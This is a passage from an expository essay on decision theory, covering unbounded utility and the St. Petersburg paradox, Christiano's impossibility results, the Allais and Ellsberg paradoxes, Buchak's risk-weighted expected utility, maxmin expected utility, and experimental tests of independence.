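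A person may also sincerely believe he gives one good strict priority over another, even though a large finite ratio between their values would explain everything he does. For example, a man might prefer that chickens not go extinct, but be willing to sacrifice every chicken on earth to spare his grandmother any risk of death. We can compare him with someone who has these utilities.

| Grandmother | Chickens | Utility |
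|---|---|---|
| dead | extinct | 0 |
| dead | alive | 1 |
| alive | extinct | 10,000,000 |
| alive | alive | 10,000,001 |

This second person would save the chickens if doing so raised the risk to his grandmother by less than one in ten million. If the man refuses that too, we can replace ten million with a larger number. Suppose every decision he will ever face either leaves her risk unchanged or changes it by at least one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Then someone who values her life more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much as the chickens would make all the same choices. He can insist that he would refuse even smaller risks, and if so he violates continuity, but none of his choices will show it. Chickens also carry influenza and provide food, so their extinction would almost certainly change his grandmother's chances slightly. If he gives her strict priority, his fondness for chickens would then not affect whether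 he saves them.

The same confusion can arise with things that seem infinitely good. *VNM expected utility theory* quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who loves life "without limit or upper bound". He says there is no finite N for which he would prefer an 80.0001% chance of living N years to an 80% chance of living forever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years. The essay suggests that immortality has strict priority for him, as in Hausner's theory. But an ordinary utility function also fits this preference. Suppose living forever has utility 1, and the utility of living N years rises with N but always stays below 0.99. Then the 80.0001% chance of living N years is worth less than 0.800001 × 0.99, or about 0.792, while the alternative is worth at least 0.8.

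### Goods without an upper limit

In that example more life is always better, but the utilities never exceed 1. A utility function is *bounded* if all its values lie between two fixed numbers. Someone who values each extra year of healthy life as much as the last has an unbounded utility function. Unbounded utility causes problems only when lotteries can have infinitely many prizes.

In the classic case, the St. Petersburg game, a casino flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if this happens on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The average payment is infinite, but few people would pay even $50 to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people care about the logarithm of money. If so, the game is exactly as good as a sure $4 for someone with no other wealth.

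Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring the problem back. If the prizes multiply a player's wealth by e², e⁴, e⁸ and so on, the logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and their average is infinite again. Prizes with this effect exist for any unbounded utility function. Menger concluded that utility must be bounded, because no normal person would stake a fortune on such a game. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) objects that Menger left out the ticket price. A player with logarithmic utility will pay anything short of her whole wealth, but even the smallest prize is worth more than that, so many normal people might gladly do the same. This is right about Menger's game, but it doesn't apply to a game that pays nothing unless the first thousand flips are all tails. The average logarithm is still infinite, so she will pay nearly everything she has, though she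 is almost certain to get nothing back.

*Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* summarises Robert Aumann's argument against unbounded utility. If utility has no upper limit, then for any probability above zero there is some prize so good that a gamble with that chance of the prize, and death otherwise, is better than a long and happy life. Many people would say that no prize is that good. The paper points out that the argument doesn't apply to the dying patient. For him a long life may be both infinitely good and the best possible outcome, so no prize could tempt him to risk it.

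These arguments show that unbounded utility has unwelcome consequences, but Leonard Savage's theory rules it out altogether. In his theory you choose between acts, and an act is any assignment of outcomes to possible states of the world. His seventh postulate implies that if you prefer an act f to every outcome that an act g might give you, then f is at least as good as g. Fishburn proves that utility must then be bounded.

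The proof uses a St. Petersburg act. Suppose utility has no upper limit. Then some act f gives an outcome with utility above 2 with probability 1/2, one with utility above 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. This act is better than any outcome x, because if we cap its prizes at a high enough level, it has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility above u(x), and removing the cap can't make it worse. Now let g be the same act with its smallest prize replaced by a better one. By the sure-thing principle, g is better than f, because they differ only where g gives more. But f is better than every outcome g might give, so by the seventh postulate f is at least as good as g, which is a contradiction.

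One could try to keep unbounded utility by treating all infinite expectations as equal. According to an exercise in Fishburn's book, this rule satisfies all of Savage's postulates except the sure-thing principle. For example, suppose you play a St. Petersburg game if a coin lands tails, and you can choose whether to get one dollar or two if it lands heads. Both choices have infinite expected value, so under this rule you are indifferent to the extra dollar.

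Savage's result also depends on which acts the theory includes. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces it to the assumption that the person has preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, when infinitely many separate events each have some chance of happening. The paper drops this assumption and allows unbounded utility. Its representation adds a term for the unbounded part of an act's utility, which it calls a bubble in preferences. A commenter on *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* likewise objects that Savage requires preferences over physically impossible acts. The reply is that we could be wrong about physics, so "impossible" usually means very unlikely, and a St. Petersburg act needs only a very small probability.

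### Christiano's impossibility results

Paul Christiano shows in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) that the conflict doesn't depend on Savage's framework or on having a utility function. His simplest result is that no preference over lotteries satisfies these three conditions.

- Antisymmetry: it is never the case that A is better than B and B is better than A.
- Unbounded Utilities: there are outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on such that an even chance of X₀ or X₁ is better than X₀, an even chance of X₀ or X₂ is better than X₁, an even chance of X₀ or X₄ is better than X₂, and so on without end.
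- Dominance: if we replace every lottery in a mixture with a better one, the mixture becomes better, even if it contains infinitely many lotteries.

Suppose Mira values all extra years of healthy life equally. She can take X₀ to be no extra years and the other outcomes to be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, each more than twice as good as the last. The first two columns show the chances and prizes in a lottery over these outcomes.

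| Chance | Extra years | Better replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | even chance of 0 or 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | even chance of 0 or 3 |
| 1/8 | 3 | even chance of 0 or 9 |
| 1/16 | 9 | even chance of 0 or 27 |
| … | … | … |

Each replacement is better than the prize it replaces, so by Dominance the new lottery is better than the original. But every replacement has a 1/2 chance of giving 0 years, so the new lottery gives 0 years with probability 1/2. It gives 1 year with probability 1/4, 3 years with probability 1/8, and so on. This is the same as the original lottery, so the lottery is better than itself, which violates Antisymmetry.

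The proof doesn't assume completeness or transitivity. Life expectancy can be infinite even if every possible life is finite, which confused a reader of *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining*, a paper that uses a similar example about one's own years of life. From the 1-year prize on, each prize in the table contributes one and a half times as much to the average as the one before it, so the sum grows without limit.

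When outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a lottery can seem better or worse than nothing depending on how we group its prizes. Suppose Mira counts a bad year as exactly cancelling a good one. A lottery gives her 1 extra good year with probability 1/2, 3 bad years with probability 1/4, 9 good years with probability 1/8, 27 bad years with probability 1/16, and so on. If we pair 1 good year with 3 bad ones, 9 good with 27 bad, and so on, every pair is worse than nothing, because the good prize is twice as likely but the bad one is three times as large. If we instead set aside the 1 good year and pair 3 bad years with 9 good ones, 27 bad with 81 good, and so on, the good year and every pair are better than nothing.

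If we accept what Christiano calls Weak Dominance, the lottery is therefore both better and worse than nothing. Under this condition, a mixture of lotteries is better than an outcome if every lottery in it is better, and worse if every one is worse. Weak Dominance is much harder to give up than Dominance, because it only compares lotteries with a single fixed outcome.

He proves a similar result for prizes that exactly cancel, such as 1 good year, 2 bad, 4 good and 8 bad. In place of Weak Dominance, he assumes that a mixture of lotteries that are each exactly as good as nothing is also exactly as good as nothing. He also assumes transitivity and that an even mixture of a better and a worse lottery lies strictly between them. If we pair the prizes from the beginning, they all cancel, so the lottery is exactly as good as nothing. But if we set the 1 good year aside and pair the rest, the other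 prizes cancel and the good year is left over, which makes the lottery better than nothing.

Strict priority alone doesn't cause these contradictions. In a footnote, Christiano considers a person who always prefers a higher chance of one supreme outcome and uses a lesser good only to break ties, much as Mira does with survival and socks. This person satisfies his other conditions. The supreme outcome is infinitely more important to them than the lesser good, but nothing is better than the supreme outcome, so the series of ever better prizes can't be constructed.

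### Ways out

The easiest response is to accept that utility is bounded. Christiano prefers this, but he notes that Unbounded Utilities is a statement about what someone wants, so it isn't clear that a theorist can reject it. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he says that the utility function "is not up for grabs". But if utility is bounded, then once a life is long enough to bring its utility close to the limit, no further extension, however enormous, justifies more than a tiny risk to what one already has.

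Another option, which several of Christiano's readers accept, is to keep unbounded utility but allow only lotteries in which very good and very bad outcomes are unlikely enough to keep expected utility finite. This is consistent, since mixing finitely many such lotteries never produces one with an infinite expectation. But a person's actual beliefs may not meet this condition. One reader argues that beliefs that give some weight to every hypothesis a computer could simulate must include a St. Petersburg game for any unbounded utility function a computer could calculate. Christiano thinks every decision would have infinite expected utility for someone with such beliefs.

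One could also allow only finitely many outcomes, perhaps because a finite region of space and time can hold only so much information. But then one outcome is at least as good as all the others, so utility is bounded. Allowing infinitely many outcomes, but only finitely many in any one decision, would avoid that bound. Christiano finds that strange too, because parents who decide how to raise a child affect every decision the child may later face.

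Infinitely large numbers solve only part of the problem. Because it omits Savage's seventh postulate, Pedersen and Alexander's theory can cover gambles with unbounded prizes and rank a St. Petersburg gamble below the same gamble with one improved prize, as common sense suggests. But its coherence condition applies to only finitely many preferences at a time, while Christiano's proofs replace or regroup infinitely many prizes at once. Anyone who accepts his other conditions gets the same contradictions whatever numbers she uses.

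The remaining assumption to question is Dominance, which the proofs require for infinite mixtures. Some readers would keep it only for finite ones. However, the usual reason for accepting it is that you end up with something better whichever lottery you get, and that holds however many lotteries there are. One reader would replace it with stochastic dominance, under which one lottery is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. This avoids the contradictions but leaves many pairs of lotteries unranked unless one adds further rules.

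People who treat all infinitely good lotteries as equal or incomparable also give up Dominance. An extra dollar may not matter to someone who already expects infinite money, but this view has worse consequences. Suppose one lottery gives a 1% chance of a St. Petersburg game and a 99% chance of a billion years of torture, and a second lottery reverses those odds. Both have infinite expected value, so this view gives no reason to prefer the second.

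Christiano at first thought that anyone committed to unbounded utility should stop describing uncertainty with probabilities and should compare uncertain situations in some other way. In a later addition to the post, he was more sympathetic to giving up Dominance and could at least imagine giving up Weak Dominance, though he still found that jarring.

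## Is it consistent to pay extra for certainty or for known odds?

The most famous challenges to expected utility don't require infinite prizes or goods with strict priority. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two choices between lotteries over three sums of money. Mongin (2018) suggests that these choices may have had more impact than any of Allais's wider theories. The options are shown below in dollars instead of his old francs.

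| Option | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| D | 90% | 0 | 10% |

Many people prefer A to B because A gives them $1 million for certain, and even a 1% risk of getting nothing seems too much. The same people often prefer D to C, because chances of 10% and 11% feel about the same and $5 million is a lot more than $1 million.

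No utilities fit both preferences. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B requires u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.89u(1) + 0.1u(5), which simplifies to 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.1u(5). Preferring D to C requires 0.9u(0) + 0.1u(5) > 0.89u(0) + 0.11u(1), which simplifies to 0.01u(0) + 0.1u(5) > 0.11u(1) and so contradicts the first inequality. The two preferences cancel, as Susan's did, because a coin flip between the favourites, A and D, gives the same odds as a coin flip between B and C: a 50% chance of $1 million, 5% of $5 million and 45% of nothing.

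The independence axiom fails. Each option combines an 89% chance of a fixed outcome with an 11% chance of something else. The fixed outcome is $1 million in A and B, and nothing in C and D. The remaining 11% brings $1 million in A and C, and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million in B and D. Under independence, the fixed outcome should not affect the choice within either pair, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

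Allais also had a version with only two prizes in each choice, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later made famous with smaller sums. In the first choice, you can have $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000. In the second, you can have a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000. In their experiment, 80% of people took the sure $3,000 in the first choice, but 65% took the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second (Echenique and Tserenjigmid 2026, *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*). If winning nothing has utility 0, preferring the sure sum requires u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). Preferring the 20% chance requires 0.2u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000), and multiplying both sides by 4 gives 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality. Economists call this the common-ratio effect, because the second choice divides both winning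 probabilities by the same number.

### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's lotteries have known probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg described a problem in which some probabilities are unknown in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball, and a winning bet pays $90.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest) |
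|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $90 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | $90 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $90 | 0 | $90 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | $90 | $90 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, since they know that 30 balls are red and there may be no black ones. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", since they know that 60 balls win.

Every bet pays either $90 or nothing, so an expected utility maximiser prefers the bet she thinks she is more likely to win. Let R, B and Y be her probabilities for red, black and yellow. Preferring red to black requires R > B. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires B + Y > R + Y, so B > R. No probabilities satisfy both conditions, and changing the utility of $90 doesn't remove the contradiction.

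The proof assumes that she faces the same urn both times. If she suspects that the organiser removes black balls when she can bet on black, and yellow balls when she can bet on "red or yellow", her probabilities differ between the choices and there is no contradiction. Such suspicion would explain some people's caution. But most people would probably answer the same way if they bet on both pairs at once, with a single draw from a sealed urn.

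### Savage's theorem

Both patterns violate the assumptions of Savage's theorem, which derives both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences over acts. Savage required these preferences to be complete and transitive, and to obey the sure-thing principle: a choice should not depend on states in which both options give the same. The rest of his postulates are less controversial. How much she likes an outcome doesn't depend on the state in which she gets it. If she would rather bet on rain than on snow for a small prize, she would also do so for a big one. She isn't indifferent to everything. And she can divide the world into events so unlikely that changing what an act gives in any one of them won't reverse a strict preference. (The seventh postulate, which limits utility, matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.)

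A person who meets these conditions acts as if she had one definite probability for each event and maximised expected utility. We can work out the probabilities from her bets. For example, five tosses of a fair coin have 32 equally likely sequences. If she would rather bet on rain than on any nine of them, but would rather bet on any ten than on rain, her probability of rain is between 9/32 and 10/32, and using more tosses narrows the range.

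The sure-thing principle ensures that these numbers add up. If red is likelier than black, then "red or yellow" must be likelier than "black or yellow", because both bets give the same result if yellow is drawn. Ellsberg's choices violate this requirement. To see that Allais's do too, suppose a draw from 100 numbered tickets determines the prize.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
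|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | 0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | 0 |
| D | 0 | $5 million | 0 |

On tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. If we cover the last column, A looks the same as C, and B looks the same as D. Savage wrote that he had at first made the usual choices, in a version with slightly different sums. After drawing up such a table, he changed his mind about C and D and felt he had corrected an error.

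### Weighting the worse results

A person who makes Allais's choices can still have a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of lotteries. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013) the philosopher Lara Buchak defends one form of it, which she calls risk-weighted expected utility. List a lottery's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let pₖ be the probability of getting xₖ or something better. The lottery's value is

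u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the person is certain to do at least that well. It then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least as well as the better outcome. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p for every p, the result is ordinary expected utility.

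Suppose that r(p) = p², and that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2.

- A is worth 1.
- B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901.
- C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- D is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02.

She therefore prefers A to B and D to C, as in Allais's example. Here $5 million is worth twice as much to her as $1 million, but any ratio between 1.21 and 2.99 gives the same choices.

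If a lottery reaches some level with probability p, then p² is the probability that two independent draws both reach it. The formula with r(p) = p² therefore gives the average utility of the worse of two draws. If she uses this formula and her utility is proportional to money, she values a 99% chance of $100 at $98.01, so she would pay $1.99 to make it certain. She would pay only 21 cents to raise a 10% chance of $100 to 11%. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would pay a dollar for either improvement.

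Neither squaring nor any other power can explain the common-ratio choices. If r(p) = pᵏ, the sure $3,000 is better than an 80% chance of $4,000 when u(3,000) > 0.8ᵏu(4,000). The 25% chance of $3,000 is better than the 20% chance of $4,000 when 0.25ᵏu(3,000) > 0.2ᵏu(4,000), and dividing by 0.25ᵏ gives the same condition. But setting r(p) to the average of p and p² explains them, even if utility is proportional to money. Then r(0.8) = 0.72, so the 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 2,880, less than the sure $3,000. The 25% chance of $3,000 is worth about 469 and the 20% chance of $4,000 is worth 480, so she switches. The same r also gives Allais's first pattern if $5 million is worth, say, 1.2 times as much to her as $1 million.

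The formula is older than Buchak's defence of it. Economists have called it rank-dependent utility and used it to describe how people choose since John Quiggin's work in 1982. Kahneman and Tversky adopted a version in 1992, with a weighting function that is steep near both 0 and 1. Chambers and Echenique (2026) show in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* that such a function, with weights and utilities estimated from experiments, also fits the common-ratio choices.

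Weighting by rank avoids a problem with simply replacing each probability by its weight. With squared probabilities, an even chance of $100 or $101 would score 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = 50.25, less than a sure $100, although it never pays less. In Buchak's formula, the first $100 gets full weight because it is certain, and only the extra $1 is weighted by 0.25, so the gamble scores 100.25.

Some rules that had no utility function are special cases of the formula. Mira's worst-case rule has r(p) = 0 for every p below 1, and ranking by the median has an r that jumps from 0 to 1 just above p = ½. Both rules violate continuity because r jumps. With a smooth r such as p², preferences satisfy continuity and part of independence. The sure-thing principle still applies among acts that never rank two states in opposite orders. Allais's options do, because B pays less on ticket 1 than on tickets 12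 to 100, while C pays more.

### Should a guarantee matter?

Buchak's defence starts from the idea that a rational person chooses good means to her ends. To do this, she has to judge how much she values each possible result and how likely it is. In Buchak's view, the person must also judge how far a chance of something better makes up for a risk of something worse, and pursuing her ends doesn't require her to settle this by averaging the values of the results, weighted by their probabilities.

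Suppose Mira would like a certain stamp and a pair of gloves, and having one makes no difference to how much she values the other. She can toss a fair coin to decide which one she gets, or to decide whether she gets both or neither. If each present is worth 1, both tosses have an expected utility of 1. She may still prefer the first toss because it spreads the good results over heads and tails, so she is certain to get something. Diminishing value can't explain this preference, since a second present is worth as much to her as the first. With r(p) = p², the first toss is worth 1 and the second only ½.

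The case for independence is that she will get only one result. If ticket 50 is drawn, her choice between A and B made no difference. If one of the first eleven tickets is drawn, she faces the same prizes as in the choice between C and D. Paul Samuelson argued along these lines in 1952. Bread can make butter more valuable because people eat them together, but a coin never lands both heads and tails, so it is hard to see how a prize on one could affect the value of a prize on the other.

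Buchak can reply that this argument examines the tickets one at a time and so misses the guarantee of a million dollars, which only option A as a whole provides. That is true, but it doesn't explain why someone who will get one prize should care about the guarantee. If the guarantee spares her worry, or regret at leaving with nothing, it changes her outcomes, and the example may no longer be about risk. If it changes nothing that she will ever have or feel, anyone who defends caring about it has to treat that concern as a basic attitude, like caring more about the near future than the distant one.

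A further difficulty is that more information can remove the preference for certainty. Suppose Mira holds A, and hears before the prize is announced that the ticket is one of the first eleven. With r(p) = p², she would now prefer B, because a 10/11 chance of $5 million is worth about 1.65 to her and the sure million is worth 1. If she hears instead that the ticket is one of the others, A and B pay the same. So she prefers A to B now, even though she knows she wouldn't after hearing either answer. This doesn't settle whether anyone could profit from her preferences.

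Johanna Thoma raises a different problem in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019). If the overall shape of a gamble matters, it seems arbitrary to consider each gamble alone rather than all the gambles of a lifetime together. With r(p) = p², a bet that adds one unit of utility on heads and nothing on tails is worth 0.25. A hundred such bets on separate coins, taken as one big gamble, are worth about 47, which is close to their expected utility of 50 and far above the 25 they would be worth if valued one at a time. Someone who applies Buchak's theory to her life as a whole will therefore treat most small risks almost as expected utility theory recommends. This hardly affects Allais's own example, because winning a million dollars would outweigh nearly every other gamble that most people ever face.

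### Several probabilities at once

Ellsberg's choices need a different representation because no single assignment of probabilities fits them. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility, in which a person has a set of probability assignments instead of just one. She calculates an act's expected utility under each assignment and judges the act by the lowest of these values.

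Suppose Mira's utility is proportional to money, and she thinks the urn could contain anywhere from 20 to 40 black balls. She then values a bet at one dollar for each winning ball in the least favourable case.

| Bet | Fewest winning balls | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | $30 |
| Black | 20 | $20 |
| Red or yellow | 50 | $50 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | $60 |

She prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", and would pay up to $10 for known odds in each case. She has these preferences because she assumes a different mix of balls for each bet. She imagines 20 black balls when she considers black, and 20 yellow ones when she considers "red or yellow".

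Her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, independence still holds when the third option, which is mixed with each of the other two, is a sure outcome, because a sure outcome is worth the same under every probability assignment. Independence can fail when the third option is an uncertain bet that does well under the assignments where one of the others does badly, as a bet on yellow does for a bet on black. Either color alone might have only 20 winning balls, but together they always have 60.

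Howard Raiffa objected in 1961 that anyone who can choose a colour can make the odds known by tossing a coin. If Mira bets on black after heads and on yellow after tails, she wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, as if she had bet on red. So she doesn't need to pay for a bet on red if she can choose freely between the other two. The argument shows that combining the bets this way removes the uncertainty she dislikes, which her own theory also implies. It doesn't show that she should value a bet on black alone at $30.

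It is harder to say which probability assignments belong in the set. If Mira includes every possible urn, the least favourable one has no black balls, and she would take a single dollar over a bet on black that pays a million. This is the worst-case rule again, applied to probabilities instead of outcomes. With a narrower set she chooses more sensibly, but she then has to explain why 20 black balls is a serious possibility and 19 is not. A defender of Savage similarly has to explain why the probability of black should be exactly 1/3, although here the symmetry between black and yellow gives an obvious answer.

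### How people choose

Allais's example was a thought experiment, and researchers at first tested it mostly with hypothetical prizes in the millions. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed data from 81 experiments and concluded that the paradox is fragile. Allais's pattern was significantly more common than its reverse, B with C, in 38 of the experiments. The reverse was significantly more common in 16, and the other 27 showed no clear difference.

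The share of people who made Allais's choices depended heavily on the experiment's design. In one experiment with imaginary millions, 44% made them when they saw the lotteries in the standard form, but only 11% did when they saw the same lotteries broken into stages, and 17% then made the reverse choices. This supports Savage's view that the pattern is partly a failure to notice what the options share. The probabilities also mattered. Allais's gamble B has a 10% chance of the top prize and a 1% chance of nothing. An experiment with real money used a gamble with a 20% chance of a top prize of about $23 and a 25% chance of nothing, and 56% of participants made the reverse choices while 3% made Allais's.

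Blavatskyy and colleagues found the paradox more often with imaginary prizes than with real ones, but the real prizes had mostly been small. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, therefore offered large real prizes to students in Nairobi. In the high-stakes version, the sure prize was 10,000 Kenyan shillings (about $80) and the top prize was 50,000, or four or five months' income for a typical participant. The low-stakes version divided every prize by 100. Each student with real prizes made only one choice, so anyone who chose the sure prize was certain to receive it.

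| Real prizes | Chose A over B | Chose C over D | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 points |
| Large | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |

Expected utility theory predicts no difference between the two percentages, apart from chance and mistakes, because everyone who prefers A should also prefer C. Raising the stakes made the violation larger. Mistakes are an unlikely explanation, since random errors pull both percentages towards 50% and would have narrowed the gap between 56.0% and 31.8%.

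Risk-weighted utility can explain the effect of stakes. With r(p) = p², a person makes Allais's choices only if the top prize is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to her as the sure one. When the prizes are 100 and 500 shillings, most people probably value the larger at nearly five times the smaller, so they gamble both times. When the smaller prize is most of a month's income, the ratio falls. Gneezy and colleagues show that several other rivals of expected utility can explain the effect in much the same way, so the experiment supports a family of theories rather than Buchak's in particular.

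The common-ratio effect has caused a sharper dispute. Blavatskyy's team reanalysed 143 experiments and found the usual effect in 85, the reverse in 15 and no clear difference in 43. But random mistakes alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose someone who maximises expected utility prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but sometimes chooses by mistake. Dividing both winning probabilities by 4 also divides the difference in expected utility by 4, so mistakes become more likely. On a standard model of errors, a person who chooses the sure $3,000 80% of the time will choose a 25% chance of $3,000 over a 20% chance of $4,000 only about 59% of the time.

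McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking for valuations. One question is what sure sum is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000. Another is what sum would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. An expected utility maximiser gives the same answer to both, but someone with the usual common-ratio preference names a larger sum for the second. Among 900 online participants, the study found no evidence of a systematic preference in either direction.

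Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that noise can also distort valuations. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, an error that is symmetric in utility is asymmetric in dollars. They prove that an expected utility maximiser's average answers can then differ by any amount. Counting how often one answer exceeds the other is safer, but it can still mislead if the errors in the two answers are related in certain ways.

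They prefer a stricter test of ordinary choices, which counts an effect only if a majority chooses the safer option in one problem and the riskier option in the other. In the example above, errors lower the share from 80% to 59% but can't bring it below half. Kahneman and Tversky's original result passes the test, since 80% chose the sure $3,000 but only 35% chose the 25% chance of $3,000. Of the 143 experiments, 41% show the usual effect by this standard and 7% show the reverse. Of the experiments by McGranaghan's team, 10% show the usual effect and 10% show the reverse.

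A sceptic can attribute even a change of majority to noise. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer the safer option in both problems but flip a coin to choose between the scaled-down options, while the others always take the riskier one. Then two thirds of the group choose the sure sum, but only one third choose the safer option in the scaled-down problem. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that allowing so much noise makes expected utility almost impossible to refute. In their 10,000 simulations of people who clearly violate it, a test that allowed such noise detected the violation 3 times, while their own test detected it 9,727 times.

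A group's majority choice can also hide what individual members choose. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make every choice eleven times. They used the response-time method that had identified genuine cycles, and it determined nearly 90% of the preferences. In the three common-ratio problems, between 9% and 14% of the students truly preferred the gamble to the sure sum, but between 52% and 65% preferred the riskier option after the probabilities had been reduced. In three problems like Allais's first one, they found a smaller effect in the usual direction in two and no effect in the third. This is the best evidence that some people really have these preferences, though it comes from a small group of students and a few sets of prizes.

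The results disagree partly because the experiments used different probabilities. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, point out that 34 of the 81 experiments on Allais's first problem used his own probabilities. In these, his pattern was more common than the reverse by 17 percentage points on average, while in the others the reverse was more common by 3. They collected valuations from 2,102 people for 20 combinations of probabilities. Near the classic probabilities, they found both of Allais's effects. Elsewhere, they mostly found a modest common-ratio effect and a clear reversal of his first pattern.

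A cautious follower of Buchak can make Allais's choices but, like an expected utility maximiser, can't make the reverse ones. In Allais's problem, the risky option lowers the chance of winning something from 100% to 99% in one choice, and from 11% to 10% in the other. If r gets steeper as p rises, as p² does, the drop from 100% always matters more than the drop from 11%, whatever the prizes. McGranaghan and colleagues also found large differences between individuals, about half of which they attribute to noise. There is good evidence that some people violate independence, but no single weighting function seems to describe them all.

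### Almost expected utility

Many of these violations are small. With the estimated weights that Chambers and Echenique use, a person prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but raising the 25% to 27% reverses her choice and removes the contradiction. They prove that if a person's violations are always small, some expected utility function comes close to representing her preferences.

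The theorem again uses p-gambles, the mixtures of the best and worst prizes. Suppose Mira finds one lottery exactly as good as the 0.6-gamble and another exactly as good as the 0.4-gamble. Expected utility theory requires an even mixture of the two lotteries to be exactly as good as the 0.5-gamble. Chambers and Echenique require only that it be as good as some p-gamble with p less than ε away from 0.5, so between 0.48 and 0.52 if ε is 0.02. They require the same closeness for every mixture of every pair of lotteries. They also assume that her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, that one sure prize is best and another is worst, and that a higher chance of the best prize is always better.

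We can then score each lottery by the value of p that makes the p-gamble exactly as good. These scores run from 0 to 1 and represent her actual preferences. By the theorem, some expected utility function matches her score for every sure prize and differs from her score for a lottery with n possible prizes by less than (n − 1)ε. This is because we can build the lottery by mixing in one prize at a time, which takes n − 1 steps, each adding an error of less than ε. For three prizes, the difference is therefore less than 2ε.

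If we instead relax independence, the bound is weaker. Suppose p and q are equally good lotteries, and we mix each with a third lottery. Independence requires the mixtures to be equally good when p and q have the same share. Chambers and Echenique allow the shares to differ by less than ε. With N prizes, some expected utility function is then within N²ε of her own score. For ε = 0.02, this bound is 0.18 with three prizes and 2 with ten, and a bound of 2 is no restriction on a scale from 0 to 1.

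The person who made Allais's choices with r(p) = p² shows how close the two functions can be. Her utilities for the three prizes are 0, 1 and 2, so a sure $1 million is as good to her as a 70.7% chance of $5 million, and B is as good as a 70.4% chance. If these chances are used as scores, A gets 0.707 and B gets 0.704. The expected utility function that gives the sure prizes the same scores as hers gives B 0.729, so it ranks B above A. But if she chose B over A, she would lose only as much, by her own preferences, as if her chance of $5 million had dropped from 70.7% to 70.4%. Over all lotteries with these three prizes, the two functions never differ by more than 0.064.

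Maxmin preferences are harder to approximate in this way. Mira values a $90 bet on black and a $90 bet on yellow at $20 each. Holding half of each bet pays $45 if the ball is black or yellow. She values this at $30, although independence would require $20. With $900 prizes, the gap grows from $10 to $100. Chambers and Echenique have a similar theorem for acts with unknown probabilities, but it requires violations of independence to become small relative to the stakes as the stakes grow. Mira's violations stay the same fraction of the stakes, so the theorem gives no bound for her.

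## Can someone want a gamble more than any of its prizes?

In the Ellsberg urn example, Mira valued a coin toss between a bet on black and a bet on yellow more than either bet, because only the toss has known odds. It would be stranger for her to want a coin toss between two things more than either of them when she knows exactly what each one is.

An expected utility maximiser never does, because an average can't exceed its largest term. Suppose a lottery gives x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on up to xₙ, and let M be the highest of the prizes' utilities. Then

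p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ) ≤ p₁M + p₂M + … + pₙM = M,

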